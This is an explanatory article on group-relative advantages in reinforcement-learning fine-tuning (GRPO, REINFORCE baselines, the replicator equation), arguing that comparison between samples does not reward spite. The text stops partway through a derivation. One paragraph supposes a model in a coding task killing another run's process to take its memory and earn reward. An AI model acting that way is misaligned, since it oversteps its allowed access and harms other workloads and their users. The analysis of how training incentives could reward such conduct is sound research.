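# Group-relative advantages in reinforcement learning fine-tuning, and why they are not competition between agents

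## What is compared during training, and what spite means

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning takes place after a language model has learned to predict text. The model answers prompts, a grader scores each answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of this training compares answers with each other. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the algorithm samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *XRPO* (2025) calls GRPO a dominant approach for tasks where a rule can check the answer. Comparison can also happen earlier, when people or other models judge which of two answers is better and their judgments are used to train the grader.

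In group-relative training, an answer's advantage depends partly on how low the other answers in its group scored. That looks like a contest, and in some contests it is worthwhile to hurt a rival even when doing so also harms oneself, which biologists call spite. Whether this kind of training can reward spite depends on what the algorithm compares and what counts as harm to oneself.

### One training step

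In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it is treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. An answer the policy generates during training is called a sample, or rollout. It may be a single line or a whole run through a task in which the model searches files and executes code.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the algorithm samples four answers. Because sampling involves chance, the same policy can return 408 once and 398, 418 and 407 the other times. The grader gives the correct answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. Many tasks have no rule for checking answers. For those, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward model trained on judgements of earlier answers usually assigns the reward.

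The algorithm then subtracts a reference value, called the baseline, from each reward to get that sample's advantage. If the baseline is the average of the four rewards, 0.25, the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the four rewards, which changes the size of these numbers but not their signs. The four samples whose rewards are averaged form a comparison group, and G is its size.

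Last comes the update. Lambert gives its core for a single answer; added up over a group, it reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y_i$ to prompt $x$. The gradient term is the direction of weight change that makes that answer more probable. A positive advantage $A_i$ moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. GRPO also limits how far a step can go, but the principle is the same. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) uses the terms positive learning for answers above the group mean and negative learning for answers below it. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every difference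 from the mean is zero and the comparison gives no signal, whether the four answers were all right or all wrong.

The same weights produced all four answers, and the sum in the formula changes those weights. Picturing the answers as four contestants is misleading in this respect, which matters later. The −0.25 that 398 receives lowers the probability that the policy will produce such a text again, but the text itself loses nothing. Likewise, 408 gains nothing from its reward, which is a number that the algorithm uses once or a few times and then no longer needs. The policy persists from step to step. Lambert notes that one to four gradient steps per batch are common practice, after which the algorithm draws fresh samples from the changed policy.

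### Hamilton's four kinds of social behaviour

The technical meaning of spite goes back to the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, classified behaviour by whether it raises or lowers the actor's own reproduction and whether it raises or lowers that of its neighbours. He named two of the four combinations, altruistic and selfish behaviour, and put question marks beside them because it was not obvious whether natural selection would favour either. His diagram marks the combination where everyone gains "Selected" and the one where everyone loses "Counter-selected", but names neither.

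Hamilton gave the name "spite" to behavior that harms both the actor and the recipient in 1970. By then, according to *Spite* (Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2001), discussions with George Price had led him to see that selection could favor such behavior after all, if the victim is less likely than a random member of the population to share the actor's genes. The term "mutual benefit", for behavior that helps both, is more recent. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) proposed it in *Social semantics* because "cooperation" and "mutualism" already had other uses.

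| | The other gains | The other loses |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **The actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

West and colleagues measure gains and losses as the absolute change in the actor's number of surviving offspring over its lifetime, explicitly not relative to the group around it. By this measure, a bird that gives up one chick so that its neighbour loses three has suffered a loss, even though it now leads its neighbour by two. Someone who counted only the lead would record the same act as a gain and would find very little to put in the bottom right-hand cell.

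The table leaves out motive. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* distinguishes the evolutionary notion of spite from "functional or psychological spite", and observes that spiteful acts are rare in animals and surprisingly common in humans. Whether a model could come to want to harm others is likewise a separate question from whether its training reinforces acts that harm them.

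Many acts that look spiteful are selfish, because the actor gains more from the harm than it loses by causing it. Male bower birds wreck the display structures of other males, which leaves those competitors with fewer matings. Some mosquito larvae kill the larvae around them before pupating and do not eat them, but the dead larvae can no longer eat the killer when it is a helpless pupa. Foster and colleagues list both among the cases that Hamilton judged selfish.

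Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, turned this into a rule. The rule is to add up all of an act's effects on the actor, including any benefit it gets because its victims now compete less. The act is selfish if the total is positive and spiteful only if the total is negative. They applied the rule to the model in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, where animals hold larger territories than they can use and so keep others out. Their version predicted the same territory size as the original, but the oversized territory evolves as a selfish trait once the total includes the benefit to the owner of its offspring facing less competition for space.

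Selfish harm can also arise in training, even without comparison between samples. Suppose two runs of a coding task share a machine that is short of memory. In one run, the model shuts down the other run's process, uses the freed memory to finish its own task, and gets a reward of 1 instead of 0. Any algorithm that reinforces high reward will reinforce this behavior, whether the baseline is the group average, a constant or nothing. An objection specific to group-relative training therefore has to be that comparison creates an incentive for harm that *lowers* the reward of the sample that does it. Here, the payoff in the definition of spite is the reward, so a spiteful act reduces another sample's reward and, on net, the reward of the sample that does it.

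### A pass mark and a curve

An exam shows how a comparison could provide such a reason. Two students each expect 70 marks, and the pass mark is 50. One of them spends an evening hiding the library's only copy of the textbook. She loses 2 marks because she didn't study that evening, and the other student loses 10 because he doesn't have the book, so they finish with 68 and 60. Both still pass, so she gains nothing by hiding the book.

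Now suppose that the lecturer grades on a curve, setting each grade by the distance from the class average. If the student doesn't hide the book, she and her classmate both score 70, which is also the average. If she hides it, she scores 68 and the average is 64. Her absolute performance falls by 2, but her relative performance rises by 4. Hiding the book is spite when measured in marks, but it raises her grade on the curve.

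If a student cares about her grade and not her marks, her act can fairly be called selfish, which is close to how Patel and colleagues reclassified the territories. That depends on which quantity we call the payoff. Either way, the curve favors an act that the fixed pass mark does not, and that is the effect to look for in training, where the reward corresponds to the raw mark and the advantage to the position on the curve. If a sample gave up 2 points of reward to take 10 from the only other sample in its group, its advantage would rise by 4.

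### From zero-sum advantages to spite

The argument that group-relative training breeds spite starts from the fact that the advantages in a group add up to zero, because they are differences from the group's average. In the multiplication example, one sample has an advantage of 0.75 and the other three have −0.25 each. In a group of size G, each point that one sample loses adds 1/G to every other sample's advantage, before any division by the standard deviation. Since the total cannot change, the argument goes, lowering a rival's score is as good as raising one's own. Biology seems to confirm that this sort of competition leads to spite, since Gardner and West show in *Spite and the scale of competition* that local competition favors selection for it.

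A tendency of the policy spreads if the samples that display it keep receiving positive advantages, much as a trait spreads because its carriers leave more offspring than others do. This can happen even though a sample collects nothing and vanishes after the update, just as a trait can spread even though each organism carrying it dies. If sabotage raised the advantage of the samples containing it, training would make sabotage more common, whether or not anyone benefited.

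*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. It takes as each sample's payoff

$$U_k = r_k - \bar r_{-k},$$

the sample's own reward minus the mean reward of its groupmates. (This is the distance from the full group average, multiplied by the constant G/(G − 1).) These payoffs sum to zero. The paper concludes that GRPO plays a zero-sum tournament, and it identifies that tournament with a kind of selection known from biology, in which finite populations select on relative payoff and so favor spite, with the comparison group in the role of the population.

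This conclusion holds only when an answer's reward does not depend on the other samples in the group. For 17 × 24, an answer of 408 gets a reward of 1 whatever the other answers are. The paper deals with rewards that depend on the other samples. In one of its examples, two answers of quality 0.8 earn a bonus for being different from each other, so each receives 2.4 if they differ and 0.8 if they are the same.

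Another popular comparison, which likens group advantages to adversarial self-play, makes that difference easy to overlook. In self-play, a system learns a game such as Go by playing against copies of itself, and a move by one side changes the position the other side has to play from. Nothing in the multiplication example corresponds to that. The comparison is based on the fact that raising sample j's reward lowers sample i's advantage. With ordinary graders, raising j's reward does not lower i's reward, though it is easy to confuse the two claims.

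To make the rewards themselves sum to zero, a designer has to write a different grader. In the countdown puzzle, for example, the task is to reach a target number from three or four integers by arithmetic. A grader could score the answers in pairs, giving 1 to a correct answer and −1 to a wrong one beside it. If both are correct, the shorter gains some amount and the longer loses the same amount. The paired answers then compete, but neither can spite the other, because lowering the other's reward always raises its own, which makes the harm selfish. A zero total therefore doesn't make spite advantageous. Spite needs a difference between the quantity the actor loses and the quantity used for selection, as there was between the marks and the curve.

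Group-relative training has such a gap, between reward and advantage, so the inference cannot be dismissed on that ground. The doubtful step is from "the advantage of 408 would be higher if another sample had scored lower" to "training rewards making another sample score lower". The second statement can be true only if a sample can contain something that lowers another sample's score. No sample in the multiplication example can do this, because the policy generated the four answers separately, no answer appeared in the context of another, and the grader looked at each one alone. Samples that cannot change one another's rewards are isolated samples.

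Suppose the lecturer in the exam example keeps the curve but puts every student in a separate room from the first day of term, each with a private copy of the textbook. Grades still depend on how the others did, so a student still moves up when a rival has a bad day. But she did nothing to cause it, and she would have had the same luck whatever she had written. (The claim that this kind of luck does not train a policy toward a different goal is a mathematical one about baselines, and it needs a proof.) If the lecturer opened the doors, a student could hurt a rival's result by hiding the rival's textbook. Samples are interacting samples when what one does can change the reward of another, as with two runs on one machine or two answers under a bonus for being different.

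## Subtracting a baseline: why comparison with an average leaves the goal unchanged

Researchers were subtracting baselines from rewards long before GRPO existed, and the proof that this leaves the goal of training unchanged is also old. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of training rules for neural networks whose outputs involve chance. After each trial, the algorithm changes every weight $w$ by

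$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_w(y)}{\partial w},$$

where $\alpha$ is a small positive step size, $r$ the reward, $b$ the baseline and $y$ the output that the network has just produced. Williams called rules of this form REINFORCE, an acronym made from his names for the factors. The update in the multiplication example has the same form, with a whole answer as the output and the advantage in place of $r-b$. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, recommend treating the whole answer as one action, and not each word fragment as an action of its own, because the grader only scores finished answers.

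The goal of this training is a high expected reward, which is the average reward over all possible answers, weighted by how likely the policy is to give each one. Williams proved that the update, averaged over the network's random outputs, follows the gradient of expected reward even when a baseline is subtracted from the reward, as long as the baseline does not depend on the output.

### The proof

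Take a single prompt and write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of answer $y$ and $r(y)$ for its reward. Expected reward is $J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, and its gradient with respect to the model's weights is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla J &= \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi(y)\\
&= \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\,\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because the grader's reward for a given text doesn't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change with them. The second uses the chain rule, which gives $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. The third rewrites the probability-weighted sum as an average over answers sampled from the policy. This makes the method practical, because an algorithm cannot list every possible answer but can estimate an average from a few samples.

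Replacing $r(y)$ with $r(y)-b$ subtracts one extra term from this gradient:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\,\big] &= \sum_y \pi(y)\,b\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\\
&= \sum_y b\,\nabla \pi(y)\\
&= b \sum_y \nabla \pi(y)\\
&= b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y)\\
&= b\,\nabla 1 = 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The only assumption about the baseline is in the third line, where moving $b$ outside the sum requires it to be the same number whichever answer the policy gives. The other steps use only calculus and the fact that probabilities add up to one. The baseline can therefore depend on the prompt or on the current weights. It can also be random, as long as it is independent of the sampled answer; its average then replaces $b$ in the last three lines.

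With isolated samples, the average reward of the other answers in a group meets this condition, because nothing in one answer can change what the others score. (If samples interact, an answer can change its own baseline and the proof no longer applies.)

Suppose the other three answers to 17 × 24 are all wrong. Their average reward is 0, so a fourth answer of 408 would have an advantage of 1, and 398 would have an advantage of 0. If the other three were all right, their average would be 1, and the same two answers would have advantages of 0 and −1. The other samples shift the advantage of every possible fourth answer by the same amount, so 408 stays one point ahead of 398. Only that gap can train the policy to prefer one answer to the other.

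The proof covers the plain update, without the limits that GRPO and an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), put on the size of each step. These limits may not matter much in practice, because they took effect less than 5% of the time on average in the PPO runs of Ahmadian and colleagues.

### An example with two answers

Since a baseline doesn't change the average update, its benefit must come from changing what individual samples contribute. Suppose a policy can give only two answers, A with a reward of 10 and B with a reward of 11, each with probability 0.5. Its only parameter is the log-odds of A, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. At equal probabilities, a small increase in this parameter raises the log-probability of A at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of B at the same rate. Each sample therefore contributes its reward, minus the baseline if there is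 one, multiplied by 0.5 for A or −0.5 for B.

| | Term if the sample is A | Term if the sample is B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 11 × (−0.5) = −5.5 | −0.25 | about 27.6 |
| Baseline of 10.5 | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

Both rows have the same negative mean, so on average training makes A less likely and B more likely, as it should, since B earns more. But without a baseline, each sample of A pushes the parameter up by 5, making A more likely, because its reward of 10 is positive. Each sample of B pushes slightly harder in the other direction. It would take 441 samples for the standard error of the average to shrink to 0.25, the size of the mean itself, whereas one sample is enough with the baseline.

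Noise of this kind can affect where training ends up. Williams discussed a unit with two possible outputs and only positive rewards. Without a baseline, its weight follows a biased random walk and can settle permanently on the worse output, because a chance run of that output makes it more likely and so sampled more often. With any baseline between the two rewards, every step goes toward the better output. The choice of baseline therefore affects how reliably training reaches a high reward.

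Subtracting the mean reward removes all the variance here only because A and B are equally likely. Williams pointed out that the mean is not generally the baseline that gives the least variance. If A had a probability of 0.9, the mean reward would be 10.1, and using it as the baseline would give terms of −0.01 and −0.81. Only a baseline of 10.9 would make the terms equal, at −0.09 each. The average is −0.09 with either baseline. Simulations by Dayan, which Williams reports, suggested that learning is slightly faster with the least-variance baseline than with the mean, but the least-variance baseline is harder to estimate.

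### Constants, critics and the other samples

The simplest baseline is a constant or a nearly constant value, such as a running average of past rewards. Williams's condition allows a running average as long as it excludes the current reward. A running average takes very little compute, but it is the same for every prompt. If a policy gets 90% of its answers right on an easy prompt and 10% on a hard one, a running average near 0.5 is far from its average reward on either. A better baseline would estimate how well the policy usually does on each prompt.

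One way to get such an estimate is to train a second network, called a critic or value function, to predict the reward. In PPO, the critic makes a new prediction after every token, the word fragment that a language model produces at each step. These predictions meet the independence condition because they use only the prompt and the text so far, not the token that comes next. The drawback is the extra computation, since, as Lambert explains, the critic is usually a large language model too, and training has to update it along with the policy.

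PPO also typically uses the critic for more than a baseline. It replaces part of the reward the sample actually earned with the critic's predictions, which reduces the noise further but lets prediction errors distort the gradient. A setting called λ controls this tradeoff. At λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, and lower values rely more on its predictions. Ahmadian and colleagues compared four values of λ while training a model based on Llama-7B on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily through 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They argue that noise is less of a problem than in training from scratch because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens. The comparison is preliminary and measures the reward during training, but it helps explain why later methods could do without a critic.

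The alternative is to sample several answers to each prompt and use the others as the yardstick. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, put the idea in their title. Once an algorithm has paid for several samples, their rewards already show how well the policy does on that input. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) traces the method back further, to Salimans and Knowles in 2014. For sample $i$ in a group of $G$, the leave-one-out baseline is

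$$\bar r_{-i} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

The leave-one-out baseline excludes the sample's own reward, so it meets the independence condition, and Kool and colleagues describe it as unbiased. Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to language models trained on human preferences.

If we draw groups of two samples in the two-answer example, both samples are the same answer half the time, so both advantages are zero and the policy does not change. The other half of the time, the group contains one A and one B, with advantages of −1 and 1, and their gradient terms average −0.5. The mean over all groups is −0.25, as before, but the variance is 0.0625, compared with about 13.8 for the average of two samples without a baseline.

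The algorithm does not search for ways to lower a neighbour's score, even in the mixed group, which looks like a contest because A does worse beside B than it would beside another A. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), which trains language models with the same baseline, states that the algorithm treats rewards and baselines as constants when it computes the gradient. The update for sample $i$ therefore contains the derivative of that sample's own log-probability but no derivative of $\bar r_{-i}$. The other answers have their own terms in the sum, and on average those terms push the policy toward higher rewards for them too.

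### Counting a sample in its own average

GRPO averages all $G$ rewards, including the sample's own. Strictly speaking, this breaks the assumption in the proof, because an answer with a higher reward now raises its own baseline. But the effect is easy to work out:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j &= r_i - \frac{r_i}{G} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j\\
&= \Big(1-\frac{1}{G}\Big)\big(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\big).
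\end{aligned}
$$

Each advantage is the leave-one-out advantage times $1 - 1/G$. In the multiplication example, the leave-one-out advantages are 1 for the right answer and −1/3 for each wrong one. Multiplying by 3/4 gives the 0.75 and −0.25 that come from subtracting the full group average. Since every sample has the same factor, the expected gradient gets shorter by that factor and keeps its direction. With 8 samples it has 7/8 of its full length, with 64 samples 63/64, and a slightly larger step size makes up the difference. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation needs separate treatment, because that divisor varies from group to group.)

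The tournament payoffs $r_i - \bar r_{-i}$ in a group add up to zero, but for isolated samples the expected update is still exactly the gradient of ordinary expected reward. On average, the policy moves in the same direction as it would if the samples weren't compared.

### The replicator equation

Evolutionary theory has an equation that looks much like an advantage. If $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ in a population and $f_i$ is its fitness, the replicator equation is

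$$\dot x_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j,$$

where the dot means rate of change over time. Types with above-average fitness become more common and types with below-average fitness become rarer. Replacing types with answers and fitness with reward gives something very close to group-relative training, and this makes it tempting to carry conclusions about animals over to policies.

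How close the match is depends on the kind of gradient. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, worked this out for a simplified policy that mixes a fixed set of behaviors. Each behavior has an adjustable number $\eta_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into shares, $w_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$. If $r_i$ is the expected reward of behavior $i$ and $\bar R$ the average over the mixture, ordinary gradient ascent changes the logits by

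$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R).$$

The right-hand side has the form of the replicator equation, but the left-hand side is the change in a logit, not a share. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same parallel and suggest viewing a single learner as a population of types that do not learn. This view is useful, but with the ordinary gradient the update only resembles the replicator equation.

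Converting logits to shares introduces another factor of $w_i$. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that this factor makes the ordinary softmax gradient slow to increase the probability of a good action that is rare. In the two-answer example, if $p$ is the probability of B, it grows at the rate $p(1-p)$ under the replicator equation and $p^2(1-p)^2$ under the ordinary gradient. With the same step size, the ordinary gradient is 4 times slower when $p$ is one half and about 100 times slower when $p$ is 1%.

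Hennes and colleagues illustrate the consequences with matching pennies, where the learner wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. In their version, the learner also has a third option that always loses. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. They measure regret, the gap between the learner's total reward and that of the best fixed choice. With the ordinary gradient, regret grows in proportion to the length of the game, because by the time of the switch the learner plays tails so rarely that its probability recovers very slowly. With Hedge, a method equivalent to a step-by-step version of the replicator equation, regret stays constant.

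The match becomes exact with the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the parameters. In the simplified policy of Barzdukas and colleagues, the natural gradient gives $\dot w_i = w_i(r_i - \bar R)$, which is the replicator equation. If two behaviors are equally good and no other is better, the natural gradient preserves the ratio of their shares, while the ordinary gradient increases the lead of whichever was more common at the start.

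A language model is further from the exact case than this simplified policy is. REINFORCE uses the ordinary gradient, and the answers do not have separate logits because they all depend on the same weights. A change that makes one answer more likely can therefore affect similar answers, including answers to other prompts.

### When an answer loses probability

The replicator equation subtracts mean fitness because it tracks each type's share of the population, and the shares must add up to one. This subtraction doesn't imply that the types compete. Suppose there are 100 bacteria of each of two strains, and in an hour one strain doubles and the other triples. There are now 200 of one and 300 of the other. The slower strain has dropped from 50% of the population to 40%, although it has twice as many members as before and the faster strain did nothing to it.

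Probabilities work the same way. The natural gradient can change each logit by that behavior's own reward, $\dot\eta_i = r_i$, which involves no comparison. Subtracting $\bar R$ from every logit's change would leave the probabilities the same, because softmax doesn't change when all the logits shift by the same amount. The comparison with the average comes from turning logits into probabilities. This is also why A lost probability in the two-answer example even without a baseline, because B could become more likely only if A became less likely.

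An answer that loses probability has not been harmed, because its reward has not fallen. In the general replicator equation, a type's fitness can depend on which other types are present, but with isolated samples, an answer's reward stays the same however common the other answers become.

In an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, one behavior almost completely displaced another without any such harm. They first trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice correctly answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then trained the model with GRPO on A questions only, sampling eight responses per prompt and rewarding correct answers. By the end, almost every response came from Alice. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero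 on B questions, although the two sets differed only in their labels.

The loss on B questions would matter to the model's users. Bob disappeared because the policy had another way to answer its training questions that earned more reward, not because Alice sabotaged him. Bob's refusal on an A question earned 0 whatever Alice wrote.

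## Group-normalized advantages in GRPO

In addition to subtracting the group-average baseline, GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, limits the size of each step, and penalizes the policy for drifting from an earlier version of itself. Only the division changes how samples compare with each other. The baseline proof doesn't cover this division, because the divisor depends on every reward in the group, including the sample's own.

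### The algorithm step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a way to train a language model on mathematics without PPO's critic. For each question, the algorithm freezes a copy of the current policy, called the old policy, and samples G answers from it. A grader gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

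Every token in answer $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. The algorithm then changes the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big],$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the policy now gives to token $t$, divided by the probability under the old policy.

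The clip function limits how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token in an above-average answer adds nothing more to the objective once its probability is 20% higher than under the old policy. For a below-average answer, the limit is a 20% fall. Clipping matters only when the algorithm makes several updates with the same samples, because at the first update the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1. The training run in *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

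The last term is the penalty for drift. For each token, it compares the policy with a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1.$$

This is zero when both models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, $D$ is about 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$, so the penalty for that token is about 0.008. The penalty doesn't depend on the other answers in the group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which a reward model is accurate, but a rule that checks answers doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from that text.

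*DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions for its training run, sampled 64 answers to each, and scored them with a learned reward model. The trained model solved 88.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 51.7% of those in MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Many later papers replace the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

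### From one right answer to four

In the multiplication example, the rewards were 1, 0, 0 and 0, and subtracting the mean gave 0.75 and three times −0.25. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2+3\times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433,$$

so GRPO's advantages are 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. They change as follows when more of the four answers are right:

| Right answers | Mean reward | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Sum of advantages |
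|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | none | 0 |

In the last row, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, define the result as zero. Adding a small constant to the divisor has the same effect.

The answer 408 has an advantage of 1.73 when it is the only right one and 0 when the other three are right too. Its reward is 1 in every row. When its advantage is 0, this group doesn't change the weights, so 408 stays as likely as it was and isn't penalized for the others' success. If the policy gets all four right, 408 is probably very likely already.

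The answers are only text and have nothing to lose. The same policy wrote all four, and its best possible result on this prompt is four right answers. Nor could training reinforce sabotage as a way to keep a right answer's advantage high, because the samples are isolated from one another. The policy could produce more groups with a single right answer only by giving wrong answers more often, and the wrong answers in those groups have negative advantages.

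### Why a sum of zero is not a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, two or more players choose their own strategies, and their payoffs add up to zero whatever they choose, so in a two-player game one player can gain only what the other loses. GRPO's advantages add up to zero only because they are differences from an average. The differences between seven daily temperatures and the week's average also add up to zero, even though a warm Tuesday doesn't make Wednesday colder.

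GRPO trains a single policy. In the table, its mean reward rises from 0.25 to 1 while the sum of the advantages stays at zero. The advantages therefore can't be the policy's payoffs, because a total that is always zero would leave it nothing to maximize.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves a stronger result for right-or-wrong rewards. He considers repeated rounds of GRPO without clipping, in which the policy fully maximizes its objective before the next round begins. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate on a prompt, the success rate after round $n$ is

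$$p_n = \left[\,1+\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)\right]^{-1},$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. Under mild assumptions, this sequence converges to a value above $p_{\text{ref}}$. With a reference success rate of 25% and $\beta = 1$, the rate is 77% after one round and settles at about 81%. With the much weaker penalty of *DeepSeekMath*, it goes almost to 100%.

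Each prompt has its own equation of this kind, so the success rate can rise on every prompt at once if the policy can adjust its answers to each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on some of them can make it worse at others, as when Alice displaced Bob. This limit on what one model can learn would exist even if samples were never compared.

The zero sum is also a design choice, and researchers can change it. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the positive advantages in a group always have the same total size as the negative ones. They tested whether this balance helps by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH problems with eight answers per question. One variant multiplied the advantages of right answers by 10, and another divided them by 10. In our group of four with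 one right answer, multiplying would change the sum to 15.6, and dividing would change it to −1.56.

Yu and colleagues measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right, for k up to 256. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary GRPO clearly improved on the untrained model at k = 1 but fell below it at k = 256 on two of the three test sets. The trained model was more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but it solved fewer problems when given many attempts. Dividing the positive advantages by 10 gave better results than ordinary GRPO on all three sets, and the lead grew with k. Multiplying them by 10 gave worse results on two sets once k was above 16. The variant with smaller positive advantages became unstable late in training, so Yu and colleagues recommend adjusting the balance between positive and negative advantages as training proceeds.

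Their explanation uses a simplified policy in which each possible answer has its own logit. The update changes the logit of an answer that was not in the group by an amount proportional to $-C\pi$, where $C$ is the sum of the advantages and $\pi$ is the answer's probability. A sum of zero leaves these logits unchanged, while a negative sum raises them and so encourages the policy to try something new. The sum therefore affects exploration. The policy was still learning to give right answers when some of the advantages were divided by 10, whereas dividing some of the payoffs in a contest by 10 would have changed what the contestants were playing for.

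### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages independent of the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 give the same advantages, 1.73 and −0.58, as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. In *MDP-GRPO*, Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) see this as a problem when the reward is the share of instructions, such as using a certain closing phrase, that an answer follows. A trivial difference can then cause a large update, and the advantages don't show whether the group did well or badly overall. Their method mixes in a second advantage, measured from a fixed reward of 0.5, so that four perfect answers all get positive values. Together with changes to the sampling and the size of the updates, this improved strict instruction-following by up to 5.0% on Llama-3.2-3B.

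With a divisor that depends on the sample's own reward, we might worry that an answer could improve its advantage by scoring lower. A little algebra rules this out. Let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the other $G-1$ rewards, and let $d = r_i - m$ be the sample's lead over them. Then

$$A_i=\frac{\sqrt{G-1}\;d}{\sqrt{d^2+G s^2}}.$$

If the other rewards stay fixed, the advantage never falls as $d$ rises. With isolated samples, an answer that always earns more than another therefore has at least as high an average advantage, whatever the group size. But the advantage cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 in a group of four. A large lead may therefore give hardly more advantage than a small one, which causes problems when rewards involve luck.

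#### The arcsine objective

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward on a prompt is the policy's success rate $p$, and the standard deviation of a single reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a very large group, the sample mean and standard deviation match these values. Mroueh shows that a right answer then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The rarer outcome therefore gets the advantage with the larger magnitude, whether it is a success on a hard prompt or a failure on an easy one.

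Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out which goal this kind of training pursues. Subtracting $p$ leaves the average update unchanged, by the baseline proof, and the divisor is now a constant for the prompt, so

$$
\begin{aligned}
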